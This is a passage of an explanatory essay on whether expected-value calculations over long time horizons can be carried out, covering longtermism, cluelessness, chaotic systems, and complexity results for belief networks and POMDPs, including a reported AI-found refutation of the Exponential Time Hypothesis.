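# Expected-value reasoning over long time horizons when scenarios multiply

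## What the calculation asks for, and how the scenarios multiply

Expected-value reasoning is a way of choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The person choosing lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. The total is the option's expected value, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest one. Insurers reason this way about next year's house fires, using long records of earlier fires. The method becomes contentious when people apply it to effects that stretch over centuries, because the possible courses of events multiply at every step and nobody has records of how such choices turned out. Critics hold that the sum then becomes impossible to calculate or meaningless.

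If a grant has a 30% chance of saving 100 lives and a 70% chance of saving none, its expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30 lives. Over a long run, such grants would save an average of 30 lives each, though no single grant would save exactly 30. Ranked by expected value, the grant is better than saving 25 lives for certain and worse than saving 35 for certain.

Over a long period, an outcome is a whole history rather than a single event like a cure or a fire. A *scenario* is one complete course of events from the choice to the *time horizon*, which is how far ahead the chooser counts consequences. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) picture history as a path through the space of all the states the world could be in at a single moment. A scenario is such a path that ends at the time horizon. The *branching factor* is the number of distinct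 developments that can follow at each step of the path.

It also matters whether we are evaluating an act or a policy. An act is a single move, such as paying for a telescope survey of asteroids. A *policy* is a plan that covers what to do after every possible sequence of observations. The survey protects nobody by itself. Its value comes from the policy of searching and, if a large object turns up on a collision course, trying to deflect it and stocking the bunkers. *Everybody wants to rule the future*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, models an intervention mathematically as a first step that closes off some later policies and leaves others open, then values it by the best policy still open. This can overstate the intervention's value, since the people who come later may not follow the best policy. A funder who expects them to make mistakes should value the grant by what they will probably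 do.

### The funder's two grants

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its strong form holds that far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill make this precise by saying that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts roughly 100 years from now.

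Their thesis does not mention expected value, but their main argument relies heavily on it. They assume that an option's worth at the time of choosing is its expected value, and they measure value as total welfare. They think the argument still holds under several changes to these assumptions. They need something like expected value because nobody can point to a particular person in the year 3000 whom a grant will save. An advocate can only offer a small change in a probability, multiplied by a very large number of lives.

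Suppose a funder has 10 million dollars and two proposals. The health programme saves 2,000 lives for certain. The risk programme shifts the chance of human extinction this century by one in 10 million. It shifts the chance downward with probability *p* and upward with probability 1 − *p*, because an attempt to reduce a danger can also feed it. There are 8 billion people alive, and 10^13 future lives are at stake. If *N* is the number of lives the funder decides to count, the risk programme's expected value is

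*p* × *N*/10^7 − (1 − *p*) × *N*/10^7 = (2*p* − 1) × *N*/10^7.

| Probability *p* that the risk programme helps | Expected lives, counting only people now alive | Expected lives, counting 10^13 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.51 | 16 | 20,000 |
| 0.501 | 1.6 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | −16 | −20,000 |

If only people now alive count, the risk programme is worth 800 lives and the health programme 2,000, even if the risk programme is certain to help (*p* = 1). If future lives count too, the risk programme at *p* = 1 is worth a million lives, 500 times as many as the health programme. The two grants break even at *p* = 0.501, so the funder only has to think the risk programme very slightly more likely to help than to harm. A small change in *p* can therefore reverse the verdict. At *p* = 0.51 the risk programme does ten times as much good as the health programme,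 and at *p* = 0.49 it does harm ten times as large as the health programme's benefit.

These numbers are close to ones longtermists use. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with anti-malaria bednets at about 4,000 dollars, so 10 million dollars would save about 2,500 people. They consider three figures for the expected number of future lives, 10^24, 10^18 and 10^14, and the funder's 10^13 is below the lowest. The shift of one in 10 million matches their estimate for work on the dangers of very advanced artificial intelligence. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century and suppose that a billion dollars would remove at least 1% of that risk. That lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 10 million for every 10 million dollars. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates.

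Their figures for pandemics are somewhat better supported and much lower. Spending 250 billion dollars on health systems removes 1% of a risk of about 1 in 22,000. Scaled down to 10 million dollars and multiplied by 10^13 lives, that is roughly 180 lives, far fewer than the health programme saves. Greaves and MacAskill regard the pandemic figure as very conservative. A large future therefore favours spending on the risk only if the spending also changes the probability enough.

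Extinction is special in the argument because it is a *persistent state*, a condition that tends to last once the world has entered it. A change within this century can therefore affect 10^13 later lives. Most of a grant's effects do not last in this way.

### Counting scenarios and policies

The funder's formula has two outcomes in it, a shift down and a shift up. Behind each of them lies a crowd of scenarios.

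In a deliberately simple model of the future, only three distinct developments can follow in any decade. A century, with ten decades, then contains 3^10 = 59,049 scenarios, and a millennium contains 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that evaluated a billion billion scenarios every second would need more than 10^22 years to evaluate all the scenarios for a millennium. Three developments per decade is also far too few for a world of 8 billion people. With four, a single century contains 1,048,576 scenarios.

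Policies multiply even faster than scenarios. Suppose the funder has two possible actions at each of the century's ten steps, and one of three developments follows each time. There is one decision point at the first step, three at the second, nine at the third, and so on up to 19,683 at the tenth, depending on which developments have occurred, for a total of 29,524. A policy specifies one of the two actions at each decision point, so there are 2^29,524 possible policies, or about 10^8,887.

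An expected value can depend on very improbable scenarios, so dropping them can change it greatly. Greaves and MacAskill give an example. Suppose someone's central picture of the future is 10 billion people per century for a million years, which is 10^14 lives. Adding a 1% credence in a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the expected number of lives about 100 times larger, but would hardly change the median.

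### Small acts and the people who come to exist

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues against assuming that most acts leave the tree of scenarios unchanged. If he is right, the funder can't consider only the few branches a grant obviously touches. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* sets out Lenman's argument in order to resist it. Lenman imagines a bandit named Richard, in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, who would never have existed if Richard had killed her too.

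Each person has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so Hitler has roughly 2^100 lines of descent from Angie's generation. That is far more than the number of people then alive, so the lines must pass through the same people many times, and most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants are probably among Hitler's ancestors. The same doubling produces changes beyond Hitler's ancestry. A change to one person in a generation leads to at least two changes in the next, then four, then eight. At that rate, one altered birth becomes 8 billion in 33 generations.

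Ordinary actions, not just murders and rescues, can change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that which child a couple has depends on the exact timing and manner of conception. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both of them are then in slightly different places at slightly different times for the rest of the day, and they delay or speed up many other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm reaches the egg. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, then differs from what would have happened. *The Cluelessness Objection* points out that deciding whether to drive on a given day is enough to start the same process.

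This affects the health programme as much as the risk programme. The 2,000 people it saves will spend decades walking down streets, delaying others in queues and having children, so only the programme's first effect is certain.

Physical systems add further branching. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until the resulting histories have little in common. The standard example is the weather, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz illustrated with the flap of a butterfly's wings. In a talk on chaos and ethics, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson doubts that a real butterfly could overcome the viscosity of air, but notes that one human breath carries 140 times the kinetic energy of a wingbeat, so saving a life would be enough to change the weather. He also gives an example from astronomy. A person moving on the Earth's surface very slightly changes the pull of the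 other planets on the Earth. After 170 million years the Earth is about a metre from where it would have been, and after 300 million years the gap is a billion kilometres. Between those dates the error grows tenfold roughly every 11 million years, and this steady multiplication makes the system chaotic.

More intelligence does not remove this limit. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that even a small initial uncertainty makes some things impossible for any intelligence to predict reliably. It adds the important qualification that the statistics of a chaotic motion often remain predictable when the motion itself does not.

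A world can be chaotic without any chance events. If its laws are strictly deterministic, each exact starting state has exactly one future, and the branches reflect what the funder does not know about that state. If some events happen by chance, the branches also reflect different futures that could follow from the same starting state. The list of scenarios is long either way, but the difference matters when defining what a grant's consequences are.

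### Why a large count proves little

A huge number of scenarios doesn't by itself make an expected value impractical to calculate, though critics sometimes argue as if it did. Suppose that each of 100 steps moves a quantity up by one, down by one, or not at all, and that only its final level matters. There are 3^100 paths, or about 5 × 10^47, but they all end between −100 and +100, so there are only 201 possible final levels. Filling in a running table of the probability of each level takes about 30,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. If value rises in proportion to the quantity, the table is unnecessary. With a 40% chance of a step up and a 30% chance of a step down, the average step is +0.1, so the expected total is 10.

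The number of policies similarly overstates the work. A planner who can see which development has occurred can start at the last step, pick the better action in each situation there, and work backwards. In the ten-step example, this requires choosing an action in about 12 million situations, counting every possible record of past actions and developments, which is far fewer than the 10^8,887 policies.

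The calculation becomes hard when developments interact, so that the value of one depends on which others occur. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If each ingredient has its own taste score and the scores add, the diner looks at each ingredient once and takes the good ones. But sun-dried tomato and pineapple may each be delicious alone and revolting together. If any combination can have its own score, 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and a diner who can imagine one per second needs about 34 years to try them all. Many future developments plausibly interact in this way. The value of a treaty, for example, may depend on who holds office, which weapons exist by then, and whether an earlier treaty has lapsed. It is therefore useful to ask of a long-range calculation how much the developments interact in producing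 value, which one can't learn much about by counting scenarios.

The funder also has less to estimate than it seems, because choosing between two grants requires only the difference between their expected values. Any outcome that is equally likely and equally good under both grants cancels out. The philosopher Fred Feldman argued that finding the better of two acts requires an estimate of each act's full expected value, but Greaves replies that the choice requires far less.

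Greaves rejects the old suggestion that the remote effects in Lenman's story fade like ripples on a pond, because the number of altered identities grows with each generation. She also rejects the suggestion that the good and bad effects will cancel. If each remote effect is an independent step of one life, up or down with equal probability, the total after *n* steps is a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. After about 6.3 million steps, that distance reaches 2,000 lives, which equals the health programme's whole direct benefit. Wilkinson concludes that, in a choice between saving five people and saving one, the chance that saving the five turns out better is practically 50% over a long enough horizon.

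The *expected* total of that same walk is zero at every step, so the health programme's expected value remains 2,000 lives however far the walk moves from zero. Greaves argues that if we have no more reason to think a given remote effect would follow from one act than from the other, we should give the two possibilities equal probability, and they then contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between the acts. This argument works only where the evidence is symmetrical. Where it is not, we may face *cluelessness*, the lack of any justified view on which option has the better total consequences.

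Shiller reaches a related conclusion from chance. If chance events are everywhere, an act leaves open a huge set of possible futures. Shiller argues that the sets left open by two everyday acts resemble each other for the same reason that two huge random samples from the same population do. Similarly, putting the three of diamonds on top of the pack doesn't change the odds of the next draw if somebody then shuffles properly. To measure the difference between two acts, Shiller sorts futures into broad classes, adds up how much the probability of each class differs between the acts, and halves the sum. By this measure, a coin toss that gives heads 60% of the time differs from a fair toss by 0.1. Choosing one brand of cereal over another might change nearly every detail of the next century but hardly change the probability that it includes a genocide.

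The argument's weak point is its premise that the futures an act leaves open are spread as if drawn at random. That seems right for cereal, but it is much less clear for the risk programme, whose whole purpose is to remove futures of one particular kind. The shift the funder cares about is one in 10 million, which would count as negligible by any ordinary standard but is worth up to a million lives in the table above. A general argument that shifts are small cannot show that this one is small enough to ignore.

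### Three charges against the sum

Critics of long-range expected value tend to run together three complaints that need different answers.

One objection is that nobody can compute the sum. Kinney (2022), in *Longtermism and computational complexity*, argues that deciding which distant catastrophes deserve costly precautions requires knowing which of them have any chance of happening, and that there may be no fast general method for finding this out, even for someone with a complete theory of how events affect one another. *Everybody wants to rule the future* goes further, arguing that even with perfect probabilities, no algorithm could correctly compare every pair of interventions over an unlimited horizon. Neither result affects the funder's formula, which is easy to evaluate. They would be a problem for a funder who tried to derive the one in 10 million, or *p*, from a detailed model of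 the world.

Another difficulty is that no one has good grounds for estimating the inputs, even when the arithmetic is trivial, as it may be for the funder. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the possibility that far-future effects are so nearly unpredictable that short-term considerations mainly determine expected value, however important the far future may be. To know which side of the break-even point *p* falls on, the funder must be able to tell 0.501 from 0.499, and it is hard to think of a study that would do it. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that serious attempts to shape the long-term future are inherently hard to predict and prone to backfire. If that is right, a funder cannot assume that good intentions put *p* well above one half.

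The remaining objection is that the sum has no definite value, so there is nothing to compute or estimate. This can happen even with simple values and probabilities. If the possible values are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without end, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, then each value multiplied by its probability equals 1, and the total grows without limit. If the values alternate between gains and losses, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever and never converges.

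Wilkinson raises a version of the problem for a universe with infinitely many people, which some leading cosmological theories allow. If our acts have chaotic effects on such a universe, then saving one person and saving five both lead to infinitely many lives at every level of welfare. Theories based only on the number of people at each level imply that the two outcomes are equally good. Many other theories cannot rank the outcomes at all, which leaves no values to average in an expected-value calculation. Wilkinson's solution is to let the position of value in space and time make some difference, which he admits is strange. The funder's example avoids the problem because it stops at 10^13 lives, though it is fair to ask whoever chose that number whether stopping there is justified.

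### A standard or a procedure

How much this matters depends on whether expected value is meant as a standard of rightness or a decision procedure. A standard of rightness states what makes an option the right one, while a decision procedure is the method a person follows when choosing. The two can differ. For example, a walker's standard may be to arrive by the shortest route, while their procedure is to follow the signposts.

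Lenman originally argued against the standard that the right act is the one with the best *actual* consequences, not the best expected ones. MIT's *Notes on Lenman*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course, lays out the argument. If that standard is true, and nearly all consequences of important acts are hidden from us, then we can hardly ever tell whether someone acted rightly, even when the act is Hitler's launching of the Holocaust. But it is perfectly clear that Hitler acted wrongly, so the standard must be false.

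Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks the actual-consequences standard has a worse problem, which is that the facts it needs do not exist. To compare helping an old lady with going to the pub, one has to know what would have happened at the pub. If the world is chancy, there is no truth about how each coin toss and each conception would have gone. If it is deterministic, "going to the pub" is still too vague, because arriving a millisecond earlier or later might mean different children and a wonderful century instead of a dreadful one. Hájek also describes a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to a fair coin. Neither "billions would die" nor "billions would survive" is true. A standard based only on what *would* happen therefore misses most of what is wrong with the act, whereas an expected-value calculation accounts for it by multiplying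 billions of deaths by a probability of one half.

That is a good reason for making expected value the standard. The MIT handout reports Lenman's rejoinder that anyone who recommends expected value because it leads to better results is relying on knowledge of actual results, which we were supposed to lack. The handout answers that the standard may have independent grounds, since it may fit the subject of morality better. This answer seems stronger, because we blame the psychopath for connecting the device even before anybody tosses the coin.

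If the sum has no definite value, the standard itself is in doubt. If the sum exists but nobody can compute or estimate it, the procedure fails, but the standard might still be true, though no one could apply it. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman, argues roughly this, putting the question of what matters before the question of whether we can reliably track it. Kinney would not accept this, because he holds that a general maxim about how to live must let people work out efficiently what it recommends in any given case.

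Strong longtermists, though, cannot retreat all the way to the standard. They make a claim about the best uses of money now, and that claim requires someone to have done at least a rough version of the calculation. How rough it may be depends partly on its audience. *Everybody wants to rule the future* accepts expected value as a private rule of thumb but objects to it as a public proof that one cause outranks another. A funder who guesses *p* = 0.6 and gives to the risk programme on that basis is betting their own money. If the same funder tells the health programme's staff that the calculation rules out funding them, they can reasonably ask how the funder arrived at 0.6.

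## Checking whether the calculation can be done at all

The funder might say that *p* = 0.6 came from a model. The model would list the events that bear on extinction this century, state how the probability of each depends on the others, and give the chance of extinction with and without the grant. Such a model would be hard to build, and even once it was built, there may be no computer that could calculate the answer from it. Whether one could is a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them.

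### Quick, slow and impossible problems

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, *n*. A problem is in the class P if some method always solves it in a number of steps no larger than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Finding the largest number in a list is in P, because one pass through the list is enough. For an input of 100 items, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

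Some problems have solutions that are quick to check, but no known method for finding them is always fast. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to zero. For −7, −3, −2, 5 and 8, the answer is yes, because −3, −2 and 5 add up to zero. Checking a proposed group only requires adding its numbers. But five numbers form 31 groups, while 100 numbers form about 10^30, and nobody knows a method for finding a group that is fast on every list. The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems like this one, where a proposed solution is quick to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most specialists expect the answer to be no.

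The NP problem most relevant here is 3-SAT. It has *n* on-off switches and a list of rules, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on." Each rule gives positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its given position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. 3-SAT is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

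PSPACE is a larger class, defined by memory instead of time. Suppose we ask, for bigger and bigger chessboards, whether White can force a win within *n* moves. A computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, so it needs little space, but the number of lines is enormous. A "yes" also has no obvious short proof, because a winning strategy must answer every reply. Checking even one policy would be laborious for the same reason. The funder's ten-step policy in the earlier example already listed 29,524 choices.

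No general method can solve an *undecidable* problem, however long the computer runs. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody wrote a checker that always answered correctly. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

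These results are all about families of problems. A single comparison, such as the health programme against the risk programme, can't be undecidable in this sense, because one of two computer programs, "print yes" or "print no", gives the right answer, though we may not know which. The theorems rule out a method that works for every case, and much of the dispute is over whether a longtermist needs such a method.

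The number of possible plans can make the calculation hard even when evaluating each plan is easy. Stenseke imagines an agent with an oracle that reveals the value of any plan in a single step. If a plan may contain at most two of *n* possible actions, the number of plans to check grows only like *n*². If it may contain any number of them, there are 2^n − 1 plans, and if their order matters too, there are more than *n* factorial. Four actions give 15 plans if order is ignored and 64 if it matters, while 20 actions give about a million and about 6.6 × 10^18. Stenseke builds on earlier, less detailed complexity analyses by Reynolds in 2005 for single actions and by Lindner and colleagues in 2020 for plans.

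### Kinney's argument from belief networks

Kinney's argument in *Longtermism and computational complexity* has three premises. Prevent Possible Harms is the premise that, for any event that might occur, we ought to take costly steps now to make it less likely or less damaging if it would cause a large enough loss. Don't Prevent Impossible Harms is the premise that no loss, however large, justifies such steps against an event that will not occur, such as Venus hitting the Earth tomorrow. No Efficient Algorithm is the premise that there may be no fast method that correctly determines, for every theory of how events are related and every catastrophic event, whether the event could occur according to the theory.

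Together these imply that there may be no fast general way to identify which catastrophes we ought to spend money on preventing. Since Kinney requires that a maxim's verdicts can be reached efficiently, longtermism would then fail to guide action, even if its values are sound. One commenter objected that most longtermists would reject Prevent Possible Harms as he words it, since it requires costly steps regardless of how much they cost or help.

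A "theory" here is a *belief network*, which consists of true-or-false statements joined by arrows. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of truth values of the statements that point to it. Suppose a treaty has a 20% chance of lapsing, and an arms race has a 30% chance of starting if it lapses and 10% if it does not. The chance of an arms race is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%. In a long chain, where each statement points only to the next, one can repeat this step for each statement, so the work grows in proportion to the chain's length. The calculation gets difficult when many arrows cross.

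In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that it is NP-hard to determine whether a given statement in a belief network has a probability above zero. The proof turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network in which a fair coin sets each switch. Each rule has a statement that it is satisfied, with arrows from its three switches, and these statements are combined two at a time into a final statement that all the rules are satisfied. The final statement has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and hence every problem in NP.

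Kinney still has to show that the result for events in general also holds for catastrophes, which might be an easier subset. He assumes that nobody can tell from a network's structure and probabilities alone which statements describe something terrible. A commenter doubted this, because intelligent agents steer away from disasters, which would affect the probabilities. The objection doesn't matter much for the result, since labelling the final statement of the 3-SAT network "extinction" already makes the problem for catastrophes as hard as 3-SAT.

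Kinney considers five replies. One is that a longtermist needs a method only for a few salient dangers, such as nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI. Kinney answers that a terrible event isn't necessarily in a sparse region of the network, where the calculation would be easy. He grants that climate models built on data efficiently yield a positive probability of catastrophe, and that nuclear weapons exist. But people with no interest in the far future also worry about those dangers. For extinction caused by AI, he found no comparable model, only surveys of researchers' opinions.

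The longtermist could instead consider only the networks that our best science supports. Kinney replies that the relevant events happen at scales between those of particles and planets, where scientific predictions are least reliable. He added in 2022 that we did not yet know whether an AI capable of threatening humanity was physically possible. That doubt is harder to maintain now that an AI system has produced a computer-checked disproof of one of complexity theory's central hypotheses.

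Another reply puts limits on harms and costs. If no harm is worse than some maximum, and every precaution costs at least some minimum, the longtermist can ignore every probability below a threshold. She then only has to find out whether the probability of extinction exceeds, say, one in a million. Kinney argues that this is still NP-hard. His proof relies on a different problem, deciding whether any single complete assignment of truth values to all the statements has a probability above a given level. This step looks faulty, because the probability of one statement is a sum over many complete assignments, so knowing it doesn't solve the problem about single assignments. For example, a statement that is certain to be true has probability 1 whether 100 coins are fair or always land heads. If the coins are fair, no complete assignment has a probability above 2^−100, but if they always land heads,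 one assignment has probability 1.

His conclusion is still correct, and it can be proved more briefly. For a threshold *t*, we add to the 3-SAT network a coin that lands heads with probability *t*, and a statement that is true if the coin lands heads or all the rules are satisfied. If *s* is the share of switch settings that satisfy all the rules, the statement's probability is *t* + (1 − *t*) × *s*. For every *t* below 1, this is above *t* exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so the threshold question is NP-hard.

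Deciding whether the final statement is more than 50% likely is probably harder than Kinney's original question. If the rules may name any number of switches, it amounts to deciding whether more than half of all settings satisfy the rules. This is the standard example of a hardest problem in PP, a complexity class that contains all of NP. Computing the exact probability amounts to counting the settings that satisfy the rules, and Stenseke reports that exact inference is among the hardest counting problems of this kind.

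Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that random simulation can quickly estimate the probability of any statement to within a chosen margin, but Kinney points out that this works only before any evidence comes in. Longtermists also want to observe the world and update, and the same 1993 paper shows that no similarly efficient method handles every network once we condition on observations. The simplest method, for example, discards every simulated history that disagrees with what we observed, which is nearly all of them if the observation was improbable. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast method for networks without extreme probabilities, but Kinney thinks longtermists can assume such a network only if they first accept limits on harms and costs.

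The number of simulated histories needed also grows with the inverse square of the margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as long. Kinney supposes that a margin of 0.05 takes one minute, so 0.025 takes four, and he calculates about 174 days for a much tighter margin. That figure corresponds to a margin of 0.0001, since (0.05/0.0001)² = 250,000 minutes. For a margin of one in 10 million, the size of the funder's whole shift, the same rule gives 250 billion minutes, or about 475,000 years.

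The one-minute starting point is arbitrary, though. By a standard bound, about 2,000 simulated histories are enough for a margin of 0.05 with a failure rate of one in 10,000, so Kinney's computer, which takes a minute, produces only 33 a second. A cluster that produced a billion a second would reach a margin of one in 10 million in six days. Greater precision takes much more computing, but without the explosive growth that makes NP-hard problems hopeless.

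The last reply distinguishes possibility from probability. Suppose a bus is equally likely to arrive at any instant between three and four o'clock. The probability that it arrives at exactly 3:30 is zero, but it could still arrive then, and if that would be bad enough, we might pay to block the road. Kinney finds this interesting but says it needs a decision theory that explains which zero-probability events are worth paying to prevent. Expected-value reasoning can't explain this, because it multiplies the harm of every such event by zero.

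The funder hardly needs to know whether extinction has a probability above zero. Several commenters suggested giving every possible catastrophe some positive probability and concentrating on the likelier ones. Kinney worried that this would lead us to spend ever more on ever less likely disasters, and one commenter answered that we should fund whatever is most cost-effective. Another compared extinction to an election, in which we sort many detailed outcomes into two broad classes and obviously give both some probability. Kinney replied that broad classes can have probability zero too. For example, in an endless series of fair coin tosses, the probability of getting only finitely many heads is zero. He is right about the coins, but the example gives little reason to think that extinction has probability zero. The funder needs to know the size and direction of the shift, and learning that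 extinction has a positive probability would settle neither.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

In the discussion below his essay, Kinney says that unless P = NP, even a sped-up copy of a brilliant human brain would need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. P ≠ NP doesn't imply this. It implies only that no method solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, such as *n*² or *n*^10 steps, on every input, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and 2^n. To exclude them, researchers relied on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Dalhousie University's *Satisfiability* states it as the conjecture that, in the worst case, any method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant *c* above zero. The strong version says that trying all 2^n settings is essentially the best method.

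A computer-checked proof has refuted the exponential time hypothesis. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a faster algorithm for 3-SAT that one of its internal models had found. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*). According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found the proof on 16 October, and OpenAI checked it the next day in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that Anthropic announced within hours that its own model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day. Two days later, in *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the refutation the week's big news.

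The new algorithm is still very slow. For 1,000 switches, the formula gives about 10^165 steps, ignoring constant factors. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field. The damage to theory is larger. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis. Their lower bounds are now unsupported, though some may prove true for other reasons.

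Cooper's theorem and the proof that the halting problem is undecidable never used the hypothesis, so both still hold. P versus NP also remains open, because the new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. But Kinney can no longer say that inference must take exponential time. OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of a puzzle as well as detecting them. One can rewrite a belief network as a puzzle of proportionate size if each statement has only a few arrows pointing to it and the probabilities have a fixed number of binary digits. Exact inference on such networks should therefore also take less than exponential time, though still far too long for large ones.

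### Ranking interventions when the probabilities are perfect

Kinney's problem is how to get probabilities out of a theory. The LessWrong essay on valuing an intervention by the best policy it leaves open assumes a genie has solved this problem, so the planner knows every probability exactly. The essay's question is then whether any algorithm could determine which of two interventions is better.

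The essay uses a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of acting step by step in a world that is only partly visible. A POMDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a set of observations. One table gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Another gives the probability of each observation. A POMDP also has a reward for each action in each state, a starting probability for each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards with every step of delay. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward.

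Because the planner never sees the state directly, she has to act on her beliefs about it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is building up, and that an alarm sounds 80% of the time if it is and 20% if it isn't. When the alarm sounds, the probability of danger rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Her next action may change both the danger and what she will learn about it. A policy has to specify an action for every possible sequence of alarms and silences, and over an infinite horizon these sequences have no maximum length.

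The essay relies on a theorem that Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon published in 2003. They proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP with an endless horizon and every number *r*, whether some policy is worth more than *r*. The reason is that one can design a POMDP in which the planner's actions have to spell out the record of a computer program's run, while chance events spot-check the record for errors. A plan then succeeds with high probability only if the record is genuine and the program stops. An algorithm that could always evaluate such plans could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

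The essay shows that ranking two interventions is no easier than putting a number on either. It uses a short *reduction*, a way of turning one problem into another. For any POMDP *M* and any number *r*, the reduction builds a new POMDP that begins with a choice between two actions. "Enter" leads into *M* one step later, and "Safe" leads to a state that gives a reward of *r* × (1 − γ) at every step forever.

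With γ = 0.9 and *r* = 50, the safe state pays 5 per step. The discounted total is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, and since the payments start one step late, choosing "Safe" is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. If the best policy in *M* is worth 60, choosing "Enter" is worth 54. In general, "Enter" is worth γ times the best value in *M*, and "Safe" is worth γ × *r*, so "Enter" is better exactly when *M* has a policy worth more than *r*. An algorithm that could rank every pair of interventions would therefore answer the question that Madani, Hanks and Condon proved unanswerable in general. Without discounting, the construction fails because the safe state pays *r* × 0 at every step. Making the safe state pay *r* once and nothing afterwards fixes this.

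How much this matters depends on how the planner adds up rewards and on what she wants to know.

| What the planner wants | How she counts rewards | Policies she considers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether any policy is worth more than *r* | Endless total, discounted or not, or long-run average | All | Undecidable |
| The best value to within a chosen margin | Endless discounted total | All | Computable, perhaps very slowly |
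| The best value to within a chosen margin | Endless undiscounted total or long-run average | All | No general method |
| The best value to within a chosen percentage | Endless discounted total or long-run average | Only those without memory | No fast method unless P = NP |
| The best policy for a limited number of steps | Total | All | Computable, but among the hardest problems in PSPACE |

The result about policies without memory, which depend only on the latest observation, comes from a 2001 paper by Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk. The essay also uses the paper's theorem that no algorithm can approximate the best long-run average when the planner observes nothing. The long-run average is an odd measure for the funder, because any finite benefit averages out to zero over endless time. The health programme's 2,000 lives would add nothing to the average.

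Discounting lets the planner compute the value of each intervention to within any margin she likes, given enough time. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per year and γ is 0.99 per year. Everything after year *T* can then add at most 100 × 0.99^T. By year 917 that is less than 0.01, so she can stop there and be wrong by no more than 0.01. With γ = 0.999 she has to look about 11,500 years ahead for the same accuracy. If one of two interventions is better, narrowing the margin will eventually show it. The computation will run forever only if the two are exactly tied, and then it makes no difference which she picks.

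For a planner who discounts, undecidability is a much smaller obstacle than the essay suggests, and the time the calculation takes is a larger one. Most longtermists refuse to discount welfare merely because it comes later, which puts them in the harder rows of the table. But a steady risk of extinction enters the sum in the same way as a discount, so the easier rows may apply to them too.

The essay anticipates that a longtermist will use approximate software instead. It argues that if the software scores intervention A above intervention B, we have learned something about the software. To conclude that A is better, we need a guarantee that the scores are close to the true values, or at least that whatever the software misses affects both interventions equally. The essay therefore recommends reporting that a particular heuristic ranks A above B. This seems reasonable to ask of the funder,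 and it applies to any method whose errors nobody has bounded.

### Whether the hard cases are the ones that matter

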